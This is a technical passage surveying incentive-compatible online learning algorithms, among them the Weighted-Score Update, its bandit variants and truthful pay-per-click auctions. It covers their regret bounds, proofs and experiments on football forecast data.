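Lambert and colleagues discuss a variant that pays each player a fraction of the pot proportional to stake times score. With the score $1-\eta\ell$ and shares as stakes, this is exactly the normalised multiplicative weights update. They note that the variant is not truthful but suggest that it is nearly so with many players, because no single player then has much influence on the denominator. The example with 99 rivals contradicts this, because the denominator still depends on the outcome, and it varies most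 when many players' forecasts favour the same outcome.

### From bets to the Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues treat each expert's share of the weight as money to bet. In each round, every expert stakes part of their share in a weighted-score mechanism, and the payout determines their next share. The mechanism is budget-balanced, so the shares still add up to one and the learner never has to normalise them.

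Staking the whole share would be too harsh. Suppose an expert makes the worst possible forecast while the others make perfect ones. The expert's share then falls to its own square, from 0.1 to 0.01, and a second such round leaves 0.0001. Recovery could take a very long time. WSU therefore stakes only a fraction $\eta$ of each share, at most one half, and the expert keeps the rest:

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\eta\,\Pi_i+(1-\eta)\,\pi_{i,t}.$$

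With $s=1-\ell$ and stakes $\pi_{i,t}$, this simplifies to

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}\bigl(1-\eta\,(\ell_{i,t}-L_t)\bigr),\qquad L_t=\sum_j\pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}.$$

An expert gains share by losing less than $L_t$, the learner's expected loss. All experts start with $1/K$.

Correcting multiplicative weights directly gives the same formula. Normalised multiplicative weights changes an expert's share by $\eta\,\pi_{i,t}(L_t-\ell_{i,t})/(1-\eta L_t)$. Multiplying this change by $1-\eta L_t$, as Lambert and colleagues do with the parimutuel denominator, gives WSU. For small $\eta$ the two updates are nearly identical. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, place WSU in the existing Prod family of algorithms and describe it as a first-order approximation to Hedge. They also state the general principle that an update is truthful if the next share is a decreasing linear function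 of the expert's own proper loss.

Under WSU, the expected next share of expert $i$ is

$$\pi_{i,t}\Bigl(1-\eta(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{i,t}]+\eta\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_{j,t}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{j,t}]\Bigr).$$

Only the middle term depends on the expert's report, and under any proper loss it is smallest when the expert reports their true belief. With squared error, a report that differs from the belief by $\delta$ lowers the expert's expected share by exactly $\eta\,\pi_{i,t}(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\delta^2$. In the three-expert example, the lie that raised the expert's expected share under multiplicative weights now lowers it.

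| Update | Report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.5 | 0.4667 | 0.3043 | 0.3855 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.533 | 0.4712 | 0.3002 | 0.3857 |
| WSU | 0.5 | 0.4167 | 0.3056 | 0.3611 |
| WSU | 0.533 | 0.4202 | 0.3018 | 0.3610 |

The incentive to be truthful is weak, however. With ten equally weighted experts and $\eta$ tuned for 1,000 rounds, a report 0.1 away from an expert's belief lowers that expert's expected share by about 0.00004. Honesty is best for an expert who cares only about share, but a small outside reward for a different report could outweigh the loss.

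### Why regret stays small

The proof resembles the one for multiplicative weights but is shorter, because it uses the shares directly, without tracking a total raw weight. Let $i$ be the best expert in hindsight, and let $d_t=\ell_{i,t}-L_t$ be that expert's loss minus the learner's.

1. A share can never exceed 1, and this expert's share started at $1/K$. Multiplying the updates together gives
$$1\ \ge\ \pi_{i,T+1}=\frac1K\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta\,d_t).$$
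2. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$, which holds for $x\le\tfrac12$, gives
$$0\ \ge\ -\ln K-\eta\sum_t d_t-\eta^2\sum_t d_t^2.$$
3. The sum $-\sum_t d_t$ is the learner's expected loss minus the best expert's loss, which is the regret. Since $d_t^2\le1$, dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging gives
$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t d_t^2\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta T.$$
4. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ makes the two terms equal and gives $R_T\le2\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

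The condition $\eta\le\tfrac12$ requires $T\ge4\ln K$, which is only ten rounds for ten experts. Because WSU is truthful, the bound also applies to belief regret. It holds for every proper loss with values between 0 and 1. If the loss is also convex, the bound also holds for a learner that averages the reports.

A learner that does not know $T$ can start with a guess and, whenever the guess proves too low, double it and restart with equal shares. This makes the regret bound about 3.4 times larger. Reports in the last round before a restart do not affect the next share, so in that round an expert does equally well with an honest report or any other.

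### Guaranteed gains and collusion

WSU also inherits a known weakness from its origins in betting. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, observe that when players disagree, weighted-score payments guarantee a profit to anyone who bets on a prediction within a certain range. The same is true of WSU. If two experts report 0 and 1 and a third reports 0.5, all with equal shares and $\eta=0.5$, the third expert's share rises from 0.333 to 0.361 whatever the outcome. An expert who knows nothing about the event can therefore gain by reporting a value between the others'. In a betting market, this means that rewards do not always go to the best informed. It matters less to a learner who wants low squared error, because a report between two extremes has a lower loss than the extremes have on average.

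Experts can also benefit from colluding, for a similar reason. Lambert and colleagues state that a group maximises its total expected payout only if every member is honest, but this requires the members to share a belief. Suppose two experts believe 0.3 and 0.7 and care about their combined share. If they report honestly, their total squared error is 0.58 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, the total is 0.50, and their combined share is larger in either case. Colluding this way increases their total raw weight under multiplicative weights, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers's result on collusion also assumes that each member judges their own weight by their own belief.

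Sybilproofness does not fully carry over either. An expert gains nothing by splitting an existing share between two accounts, but WSU gives every account $1/K$ at the start, so an expert who registers twice begins with nearly double the share. Truthfulness also applies only to the next round, and an expert who plans further ahead can gain slightly by lying.

### Football forecasts

To test how truthfulness affects regret in practice, Freeman and colleagues ran the algorithms on predictions from a public FiveThirtyEight contest, in which people gave probabilities for the winners of American football games. They used two seasons of 267 games each. Of the 15,702 people who took part in 2018–19 and the 15,140 in 2019–20, only 302 and 375, respectively, predicted every game. For each group size $K$, Freeman and colleagues drew ten random groups from those who did, ran each algorithm 50 times per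 group and measured regret under squared error.

WSU and multiplicative weights had almost identical regret, both when the learner selected one forecaster and when it averaged the reports. Hedge did better than both. The near-tie between the first two is expected from their formulas, because $\eta$ is about 0.08 with five experts and 267 rounds, and their updates hardly differ at such a low rate.

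Every algorithm received the same recorded reports, so the comparison measures only what the learner gives up by using WSU when reports are fixed. It does not measure the harm from lying under multiplicative weights or Hedge, which WSU is meant to prevent. That harm might well be small here for experts who look one round ahead. For example, if a forecaster believes 0.5 and four rivals all report 0, the forecaster's best report under multiplicative weights at this learning rate is about 0.51. The recorded reports may also have differed from the forecasters' beliefs, since FiveThirtyEight ran a public leaderboard.

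Freeman and colleagues also simulated 50 experts over 2,500 rounds. The event had a probability of 0.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, and the experts drew their beliefs at random from three different ranges. WSU again matched multiplicative weights, but Hedge did worse than both. That does not contradict the theory, because Hedge's better guarantee is only an upper bound on its worst-case regret. Learners that averaged the reports had negative regret, meaning they beat every expert. This was due more to the simulated experts than to the algorithms. The experts' errors largely cancelled, so a plain average predicted close to 0.5 and lost about 0.25 per round, while the most accurate group of experts lost about 0.31.

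### The faster rate for squared error

Hedge's advantage in the football data reflects a real gap in the theory. When a learner averages the reports, its squared error is lower than the experts' weighted average error by exactly the weighted variance of their reports:

$$\sum_j\pi_j(p_j-r)^2=(\bar p-r)^2+\sum_j\pi_j(p_j-\bar p)^2.$$

Hedge can use this saving to keep a constant learning rate however long the series is, which gives it $O(\ln K)$ regret. WSU cannot simply do the same. Suppose that one expert always reports 0.25 and another always reports 0.75, with $\eta=0.5$. The first expert's loss is lower by 0.5 when the outcome is 0 and higher by 0.5 when it is 1. If the first expert's share is very small, WSU multiplies it by about 1.25 after a 0 and by about 0.75 after a 1. After one 0 and one 1, the expert has only about 94 per cent of its original share, even though the two experts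 have done equally well, whereas Hedge would return the share to its original value.

An adversary can use this drag to force linear regret. It opens with about twenty 1s, which push the first expert's share below 1 per cent, and then repeats a cycle of five 0s and four 1s. In each cycle, the first expert does better by 0.5 but still loses about 3 per cent of their share. The learner keeps predicting close to 0.75 and falls behind the first expert by about another 0.05 per round indefinitely. A smaller $\eta$ weakens the drag, so WSU needs a learning rate that shrinks as $T$ grows.

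This rules out one way to reach the faster rate, but a different truthful algorithm might still achieve it. Freeman and colleagues leave the question open, and Sadeghi and Fazel still listed it as open in 2023. The uniqueness theorem shows that an algorithm with all five properties must have the weighted-score form if it computes the next shares smoothly from only the current shares, the reports and the outcome. A faster algorithm would therefore have to adjust its learning rate or its scoring rule, use the past in some other way, or give up a property such as sybilproofness.

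Sadeghi and Fazel improve the bound for easy problems. If $\eta$ is tuned to the size of the losses, WSU has regret $O(\sqrt{\Lambda\ln K}+\ln K)$, where $\Lambda$ is the learner's total loss. When some expert is almost always right, $\Lambda$ stays small and the bound is close to order $\ln K$. When nobody can predict the events with confidence, $\Lambda$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound is again of order $\sqrt T$.

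### Selecting several experts at once

Many contests reward a group of top forecasters, and a learner may also want to consult several experts. Sadeghi and Fazel let the learner select $m$ of the $K$ experts in each round and compare it with the best fixed set of $m$. They measure a set's value as either 1 minus the average loss of its members or 1 minus the product of their losses. The second measure is high if any member is right. It suits a computer cache, for example, where each expert predicts the next file a user will request, and storing $m$ predictions succeeds if any of them is correct.

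The obvious method is to run WSU and treat every possible set of experts as a single "expert". With 100 experts and sets of five, it must keep about 75 million shares. Its regret is $O(\sqrt{mT\ln(K/m)})$, which is larger than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt m$ when the value is an average.

For averages, Sadeghi and Fazel remove that factor with an algorithm called Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each expert's total past loss and selects the $m$ experts with the lowest results. The algorithm is only approximately truthful, meaning that an expert's best report is close to the expert's belief. With noise from the Laplace distribution, the distance between them is at most $2/(\eta-2)$, where $\eta=\sqrt{T/\ln(K/m)}$ now sets the amount of noise. The guarantee is useful only over a long series. For 284 games, 100 experts and sets of five, the bound is 0.26, and lowering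 it to 0.01 takes about 120,000 rounds.

Their other algorithm fills $m$ slots in order, using a separate copy of WSU for each. When a set's value is an average, each copy scores experts only on their own losses, so experts maximise their expected share in every slot by reporting honestly. The regret is $O(\sqrt{mT\ln K}+m\ln K)$. Even in this case, the honesty guarantee applies only to each slot separately, because an expert's chance of filling at least one slot is not a linear function of the shares.

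Sadeghi and Fazel also claim exact truthfulness when the value depends on the product of losses, but their proof has a gap. The reward for the last slot is the product of two factors, 1 minus the expert's own loss and the product of the losses of the experts already selected. They treat the second factor as a constant because the expert cannot influence it, although it depends on the outcome. Suppose the learner selects two experts and the first has reported 0.2. The first expert's loss is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, so a good forecast for the second slot is rewarded sixteen times as much if the event happens. An expert who believes 0.5 would maximise the expected reward for that slot by reporting 0.94. Normalised multiplicative weights has the same problem, because the stakes there also vary with the outcome, but the distortion here is much larger and does not shrink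 with the learning rate.

Sadeghi and Fazel tested both algorithms on the 2022–23 football contest, using the average as the measure of value. Of 9,982 entrants, 274 had predicted all 284 games. The two algorithms had similar regret when choosing sets of five from 20 or 100 forecasters. They simulated lying under the approximately truthful algorithm by shifting each report by a random amount within the theoretical limit. Random errors can partly cancel across forecasters, but strategic errors may all be in the same direction, so this test does not measure the harm from strategic reports either.

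## Truthfulness when the learner sees only one report per round

WSU uses every expert's loss to update the shares, so the learner has to collect every report in every round, which can be expensive. Mortazavi and colleagues describe a forecasting agency that pays one forecaster a fixed fee, say $1,000, to research an event and report a probability. The other forecasters don't report and aren't paid. In this setting, an expert's chance of being selected is also its chance of earning the next fee.

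Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to this bandit setting and kept it truthful, but their regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, faster than the $\sqrt T$ of EXP3. Mortazavi and colleagues then proved that no choice of the algorithm's parameters closes the gap, which suggested that truthfulness might require higher regret when the learner sees only one report. *PRODuctive bandits*, the conference version of Zimmert and Marinov's 2024 paper, shows that it does not for experts who look one round ahead. It gives truthful algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order even when experts are honest.

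### Why estimated losses break WSU

EXP3 is not truthful, because it applies Hedge's exponential factor to estimated losses. The distortion can also be larger than in Hedge. EXP3's original tuning sets $\eta=\gamma/K$, so if the learner selects an expert almost only through exploration, the update multiplies that expert's share by about $e^{-\ell}$. Such an expert, with a belief of 0.8, does best by reporting about 0.90. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because under this tuning the selection probability falls in proportion, and the loss is divided by that probability.

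The obvious remedy is to put EXP3's loss estimates into WSU's linear update. Suppose the learner selects expert $i$ with probability $\pi_{i,t}$ and divides the observed loss by that probability. The division cancels the share in WSU's formula, and the selected expert's next share is

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}\,(1-\pi_{i,t}).$$

The deduction no longer shrinks with the share. At $\eta=0.01$, an expert with a share of 0.005 and a loss of 1 is left with a share of about −0.005. If there is only one other expert, that expert's share rises from 0.995 to about 1.005. EXP3 keeps every share between 0 and 1 by multiplying by an always-positive exponential factor and then dividing by the total weight, but these two steps also make it untruthful.

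### WSU with uniform exploration

Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by giving every expert a minimum chance of selection. Their algorithm, WSU-UX, starts all shares at $1/K$ and repeats three steps.

1. It selects an expert with EXP3's probability $\tilde\pi_{i,t}$, which mixes the shares with a fraction $\gamma$ of uniform exploration.
2. It computes EXP3's loss estimates $\hat\ell_{i,t}$.
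3. It applies the WSU update to the estimates:

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}\Bigl(1-\eta\bigl(\hat\ell_{i,t}-\textstyle\sum_j\pi_{j,t}\hat\ell_{j,t}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Since $\tilde\pi_{i,t}$ is at least $\gamma/K$, no estimate exceeds $K/\gamma$. The algorithm requires $\eta K/\gamma\le\tfrac12$, so an expert loses at most half their share in one round. With ten experts, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\eta=0.01$, the expert with a share of 0.005 is now selected with probability 0.024, and a loss of 1 reduces the share to about 0.003.

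The exploration does not affect incentives. If the learner selects expert $i$, that expert's next share is

$$\pi_{i,t}-\eta\,\frac{\pi_{i,t}}{\tilde\pi_{i,t}}\,(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\ell_{i,t}.$$

Everything that determines the expert's share, except the loss, is fixed before the expert reports. The share therefore falls linearly with the loss, and because the loss is proper, the expert does best by reporting honestly. The other experts make no report that round, so they cannot misreport.

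### Where the slower rate comes from

The regret proof repeats the one for WSU with estimated losses. That proof ends with the term $\eta\sum_t d_t^2$, where $d_t$ is the best expert's loss minus the learner's. Under full information, $d_t^2$ is at most 1. With estimates it can be far larger, because the expected square of an expert's estimated loss is

$$\tilde\pi_{i,t}\left(\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{\tilde\pi_{i,t}}\right)^2=\frac{\ell_{i,t}^2}{\tilde\pi_{i,t}}.$$

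Averaging this over all experts, weighted by their shares, nearly cancels the denominators and leaves at most $2K$. For the best expert alone nothing cancels, and the expected square can be as large as $K/\gamma$. Freeman and colleagues therefore obtain

$$\mathbb E[R_T]\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\gamma T+\frac{\eta KT}{\gamma}+2\eta KT.$$

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, the second is the regret from exploring, and the third comes from noise in the best expert's estimates. Their product is $KT^2\ln K$ whatever the values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$, so at least one of them must be at least $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$. The paper's tuning gives a bound of $2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$. With ten experts and 100,000 rounds, this is about 0.31 per round, compared with 0.04 for EXP3. WSU-UX would need about 46 million rounds to guarantee 0.04.

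EXP3's bound contains only the average over experts. Under Hedge, the logarithm of a raw weight is proportional to the sum of the estimated losses, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. They do not cancel under WSU, where a share multiplied by 1.25 and then by 0.75 ends up smaller than it began. Loss estimates in the bandit setting are much noisier than actual losses, so this shrinkage is much stronger. It disappears only if the best expert never has a loss, and Freeman and colleagues point out that WSU-UX then has the same regret guarantee as EXP3.

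### Experiments against EXP3

On the FiveThirtyEight football forecasts, WSU-UX had only slightly higher regret than EXP3. In the simulations with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds, the two were almost identical in the first half, before the probability of the event changed. Freeman and colleagues suggested that WSU-UX might have a better rate than they had proved.

The tests were too short to settle this. Regret cannot exceed $T$, and the $T^{2/3}$ bound falls below $T$ only after $128K\ln K$ rounds. For five forecasters, that is about 1,030 games, but a season has only 267. For 50 simulated experts, it is about 25,000 rounds. WSU-UX also learns slowly over such short series. With the theorem's tuning for five forecasters and one season, $\eta$ is about 0.008. A forecaster whose squared error is 0.05 lower per game than a rival's would finish the season with a share only about 11 per cent larger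 than the rival's.

### The lower bound for WSU-UX

Mortazavi and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches the $T^{2/3}$ rate for WSU-UX. It holds for any constant $\eta$ and $\gamma$ below one half that satisfy $\eta K/\gamma\le\tfrac12$, even if the designer chooses them knowing $T$. For every such choice and all sufficiently large $T$, some sequence of losses causes regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$. The proof needs only two experts and considers three cases.

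- If $\eta<T^{-2/3}$, the algorithm learns too slowly. When one expert is always right and the other always wrong, it takes on the order of $1/\eta$ rounds to abandon the wrong one.
- If $\gamma>T^{-1/3}$, it explores too much. On the same sequence, it selects the wrong expert with probability at least $\gamma/2$ in every round, which costs more than $T^{2/3}/2$ in total.
- For all other values, the best expert starts badly.

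In the last case, two experts are always certain and always disagree, so in each round one loses 1 and the other loses 0. Expert 1 is wrong for the first $T/100$ rounds and right after that, so its total loss is $T/100$, much lower than expert 2's.

Hedge with full information would perform well here. Expert 1's weight relative to expert 2's is multiplied by $e^{-\eta}$ each round in the first phase and by $e^{\eta}$ each round in the second. The learner therefore returns to expert 1 after about another $T/100$ rounds, having lost about as much as expert 1 did.

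Under WSU-UX, expert 1's share soon becomes so small that the learner selects this expert only through exploration, with probability about $\gamma/2$. Each time, the estimated loss is about $2/\gamma$, and the update multiplies the share by about $1-2\eta/\gamma$. The logarithm of the share falls on average by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\left[-\ln\left(1-\frac{2\eta}{\gamma}\right)\right]\approx\eta+\frac{\eta^2}{\gamma}$$

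per round. The actual losses justify a fall of only $\eta$, and the rest is the drag. Over the first phase, the drag adds up to about $\eta^2T/(100\gamma)$. Expert 1's share then recovers at a rate of about $\eta$ per round, so the learner needs roughly $\eta T/(100\gamma)$ extra rounds to return to expert 1 and loses 1 in each of them.

Tuning therefore cannot help. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ would require $\eta$ and $\gamma$ both to be of order $1/\sqrt T$, but then $\eta/\gamma$ stays constant and the drag adds regret proportional to $T$. For example, with $\gamma=4\eta$, the least exploration the algorithm allows for two experts, the logarithm of the share falls about 39 per cent too fast, which adds regret of about 0.4 per cent of $T$.

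The formal proof shows that regret on this sequence is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}+c_2\frac{\eta KT}{\gamma}+c_3\gamma T$$

for some positive constants. These are the main terms of the upper bound, and they again have a fixed product for a given $T$. Most of the work goes into showing that expert 1's share does recover. Mortazavi and colleagues use a concentration inequality to show that, with high probability, the share does not fall too far in the first phase and is back to at least one quarter after another $T/5$ rounds. Such a sequence would have been nearly invisible in the football data, where the bad start would last less than three games.

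The theorem applies only to WSU-UX, and Mortazavi and colleagues say that a different truthful algorithm might achieve $\sqrt T$ regret. They considered WSU-UX a natural candidate because an algorithm that computes the next shares from only the current shares, the reports and the outcome can be truthful only if its update is a budget-balanced and truthful wagering mechanism.

### Biasing the losses

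There was still enough room. A truthful update has to be linear in the selected expert's loss, but its slope can depend on anything the learner knows before the expert reports, including the selection probability. Zimmert and Marinov use this freedom to change one line of WSU-UX. They reduce the observed loss before dividing it:

$$\hat\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{\tilde\pi_{i,t}}\left(1-\frac{\eta}{\tilde\pi_{i,t}}\right)\quad\text{for the selected expert}.$$

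For an expert with a selection probability of 0.1 and a loss of 0.3, this lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.7 when $\eta=0.01$. The discount is larger for experts the learner rarely selects, who are also the ones the drag hurts most. An expert cannot influence its discount, so honest reporting is still its best choice.

The size of the discount comes from comparing the linear update with Hedge. For small $x$, $e^{-\eta x}$ is approximately $1-\eta x+\eta^2x^2/2$, and WSU omits the squared term. Adding it would make the update quadratic in the loss and therefore no longer truthful. But losses lie between 0 and 1, so $\ell^2\le\ell$ and a linear correction can offset the quadratic term. In the regret proof, the discount lowers the best expert's estimated loss by $\eta\ell/\tilde\pi$ per round on average, which is at least as large as the quadratic term $\eta\ell^2/\tilde\pi$. Together, the discounts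 on all the experts add at most $2\eta K$ per round to the learner's regret bound.

The regret is $O(\sqrt{KT\ln K})$, the same order as EXP3. The published theorem sets $\gamma=\eta K/2$, but the paper's analysis needs $\gamma\ge 2\eta K$ to keep the shares valid. Setting $\gamma=2\eta K$ fixes this without changing the rate and gives a bound of $\ln K/\eta+6\eta KT$, or about $4.9\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ at the best $\eta$.

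### An update without division

Zimmert and Marinov's second algorithm, LB-Prod, uses the observed loss directly and needs neither exploration nor a correction. If the learner selects expert $A$, the update is

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}-\eta\,\pi_{A,t}\ell_{A,t}\left(\mathbf 1[i=A]-\frac{\pi_{i,t}^2}{\sum_j\pi_{j,t}^2}\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1[i=A]$ is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the others. In other words, the learner takes $\eta\pi_{A,t}\ell_{A,t}$ from the selected expert and divides it among all the experts in proportion to their squared shares. Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $\eta=0.1$, and the learner selects the second expert, whose loss is 0.64. It deducts 0.0192 and redistributes it, so the new shares are about 0.513, 0.285 and 0.202.

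No expert can lose more than a fraction $\eta$ of their share in a round, so the shares stay valid for any $\eta$ below 1. The selected expert's next share falls linearly with their own loss, so LB-Prod is truthful under any proper loss.

The redistribution rule makes up for the missing division. The learner selects expert $i$ with probability equal to its share $\pi_i$ and then deducts an amount proportional to $\pi_i$, so the average deduction is proportional to $\pi_i^2$. The rule returns the deducted amount to the experts in proportion to their squared shares, which makes the expected change in share $\eta\pi_i^2(c_t-\ell_i)$, where $c_t$ is the average loss weighted by squared shares. An expert therefore gains share on average if its loss is below $c_t$. Small shares change slowly, which keeps the noise low without a minimum selection probability.

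The update is a linear approximation to an existing bandit method that uses a logarithmic barrier to keep shares away from zero. Its regret is at most

$$2+\frac{K\ln T}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta T}{1-\eta}.$$

The last line of the published proof has a 4 instead of the final 2, but the lemma it uses supports the 2. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{K\ln T/(2T)}$ gives a bound of $O(\sqrt{KT\ln T})$.

LB-Prod is not sybilproof, because splitting an account changes the squared shares. A poor forecaster can lose share more slowly by dividing it between two accounts. The incentive to report honestly is also still small. With ten equally weighted experts and $\eta$ tuned for 1,000 rounds, a selected expert who reports 0.1 away from their belief loses about 0.00017 of expected share.

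### Removing the logarithm

A third algorithm, TS-Prod, combines biased losses with a different regulariser. Its stated regret is $O(\sqrt{KT}+K\ln T)$, which matches the lower bound for honest experts up to a constant factor when $T$ is large. It does not require knowing $T$ in advance. Regret falls to $O(\sum_i\ln T/\Delta_i)$ when each expert's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is best. Here the sum covers the other experts, and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between expert $i$'s average loss and the best expert's.

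However, the constants printed for TS-Prod do not work. The paper sets $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{K+26t}$, and with ten experts this makes the first update give the nine unselected experts negative shares, regardless of the loss. Replacing $K$ in this formula with a large enough multiple of $K$ satisfies the conditions of the proof and appears to leave the order of the bound unchanged.

The table compares the guarantees for ten experts and 100,000 rounds.

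| Algorithm | Truthful for myopic experts | Order of regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | No | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | 0.04 |
| WSU-UX | Yes | $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$ | 0.31 |
| WSU-UX with biased losses | Yes | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | 0.07 |
| LB-Prod | Yes | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | 0.10 |
| TS-Prod | Yes | $\sqrt{KT}+K\ln T$ | No usable constant |

The $T^{2/3}$ rate therefore came from WSU-UX with unbiased loss estimates, and truthfulness did not require it. For myopic experts and a proper loss, exact truthfulness increases worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor, and by only a constant factor if the repaired TS-Prod is correct. In some auctions, however, truthfulness does force regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For experts who plan further ahead, the algorithm of Komiyama and colleagues has regret of about $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}$, but there is no proof that a truthful algorithm must do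 this badly.

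## The regret cost of truthfulness in bandit auctions

Truthfulness does slow learning in auctions that sell advertising space on web pages. Advertisers pay only when a user clicks, so the auctioneer has to learn how often users click on each ad while already selling the space. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, studied the total value that such an auction creates, and Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, studied its revenue. Both groups independently proved that a strong form of truthfulness raises regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $T^{2/3}$. Part of this increase comes from how strictly they define truthfulness, and random payments can remove that part.

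### The pay-per-click model

The simplest version has one advertising slot, $K$ advertisers and $T$ rounds. Advertiser $i$ privately knows the value $v_i$ of a click and submits a bid $\beta_i$ before the first round. In each round the mechanism shows one ad and observes whether the user clicks. Users click on ad $i$ with a fixed probability $\rho_i$, the click rate, which nobody knows at the start. After the last round the mechanism charges the advertisers. An advertiser's utility is $v_i$ times the number of clicks received, minus the payment.

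If every bid is honest, choosing which ad to show is an ordinary bandit problem in which a click on ad $i$ is worth $v_i$. Regret compares the mechanism with one that always shows the best ad:

$$R_T=T\max_i v_i\rho_i-\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{i_t}\rho_{i_t}\Bigr],$$

where $i_t$ is the advertiser whose ad appears in round $t$. Payments do not enter this formula, because whatever an advertiser pays, the auctioneer receives. Standard bandit algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ here, up to logarithmic factors.

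If click rates were known, a second-price auction would make truthful bidding optimal. Suppose A bids 2.00 per click with a click rate of 0.10, and B bids 1.50 with a click rate of 0.12. Showing A's ad is worth 0.20 per round and showing B's is worth 0.18, so A wins and pays 0.18/0.10 = 1.80 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won. A cannot lower this price by bidding less, and a bid below 1.80 would lose it clicks that are worth more than they cost.

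Both papers require honest bidding to be an advertiser's best strategy regardless of how others bid and which ads users would have clicked on. An advertiser therefore never regrets bidding honestly, even in hindsight, and needs no beliefs about click rates.

### Prices that depend on unseen clicks

A classic result by Myerson, which Archer and Tardos extended, leaves almost no freedom in setting payments. Honest bidding can be optimal only if a higher bid never brings an advertiser fewer clicks. If bidders with a value of zero pay nothing, the payment must then be

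$$P_i=\beta_i\,C_i(\beta_i)-\int_0^{\beta_i}C_i(x)\,dx,$$

where $C_i(x)$ is the number of clicks that advertiser $i$ would have received with a bid of $x$. In effect, the advertiser pays for each successive click the lowest bid that would have secured it.

This payment depends on what would have happened at lower bids, which bandit feedback may not reveal. Suppose A and B compete over two rounds and B bids 1. The mechanism shows the higher bidder's ad in round 1. If it shows A's ad first, it shows A's again in round 2. If it shows B's ad first and the user clicks, it shows B's again. If the user ignores B's ad, the mechanism switches to A's, provided A bid more than half as much as B.

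A bids 2, and users click on A's ad in both rounds. The first click should cost A 1, because a bid below 1 would have lost round 1. With a bid between 0.5 and 1, A would have won round 2 only if the first user had ignored B's ad. The second click should therefore cost 0.5 if that user would have ignored B's ad and 1 if the user would have clicked on it. A's total is either 1.50 or 2.00, and the mechanism cannot determine which, because it never showed B's ad to that user. Charging an average would require knowing B's click rate, which the mechanism is still estimating.

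Devanur and Kakade point out that an earlier auction by Gonen and Pavlov is not truthful, contrary to its designers' claim, because the only prices that would make it truthful depend on clicks the auctioneer does not observe.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins show that a deterministic mechanism can avoid the problem only by separating exploration from exploitation. They call a round influential if, for some bids, a click in that round could change which ad the mechanism shows later. An allocation rule is exploration-separated if the bids never affect which ad it shows in an influential round. The rule in the example is not exploration-separated, because the bids determine which ad appears in round 1, and a click on B's ad in that round affects round 2.

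Their theorem for two advertisers covers deterministic allocation rules that do not depend on the currency unit and whose choices do not change with very small changes in a bid. Such a rule has payments that make it truthful, with a zero-value bidder paying nothing, if and only if it meets two conditions:

- it is exploration-separated;
- raising a bid never loses an advertiser a round.

With more than two advertisers, the first condition is weaker. If a click in one round could affect an advertiser's later rounds, a higher bid from that advertiser must not change who appears in the earlier round.

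### Where the $T^{2/3}$ rate comes from

Both papers use nearly the same simple mechanism to achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The version in Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins works as follows.

1. It shows every ad $n$ times without charging anyone, and counts the clicks $c_i$ on each.
2. It shows the ad with the highest $c_i\beta_i$ in all remaining rounds.
3. For each of these later clicks, the winner pays the second-highest $c_j\beta_j$ divided by the winner's own $c_i$.

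The bids do not affect the click counts, and the mechanism fixes $n$ in advance. This leaves a second-price auction with fixed weights, so honest bidding is optimal.

Suppose that no click is worth more than 1. Exploration then costs at most $Kn$. An estimate from $n$ displays is typically off by something of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the mechanism may choose an ad that is worse by about that much and keep showing it for the rest of the auction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is

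$$Kn+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

The two terms are equal when $n=(T/K)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The example below shows how the terms balance with ten advertisers and 100,000 rounds.

| Displays per ad | Cost of exploring | Cost of choosing wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 464 | 4,640 | 4,640 | 9,280 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,240 | 22,240 |

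On the same rough scale, an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of $\sqrt{KT}=1{,}000$. It stops showing an ad as soon as the clicks and bids together suggest that the ad is not the best, and it keeps learning from the ads it still shows. The truthful mechanism has to ignore the bids while it learns and ignore new clicks afterwards. Its disadvantage also grows with time, because running the auction eight times as long quadruples $T^{2/3}$ but multiplies $\sqrt T$ by only about 2.8.

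### The lower bounds for welfare and revenue

No other exploration-separated rule can do much better. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that every deterministic exploration-separated rule has worst-case welfare regret of order at least $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when values can be as high as 1.

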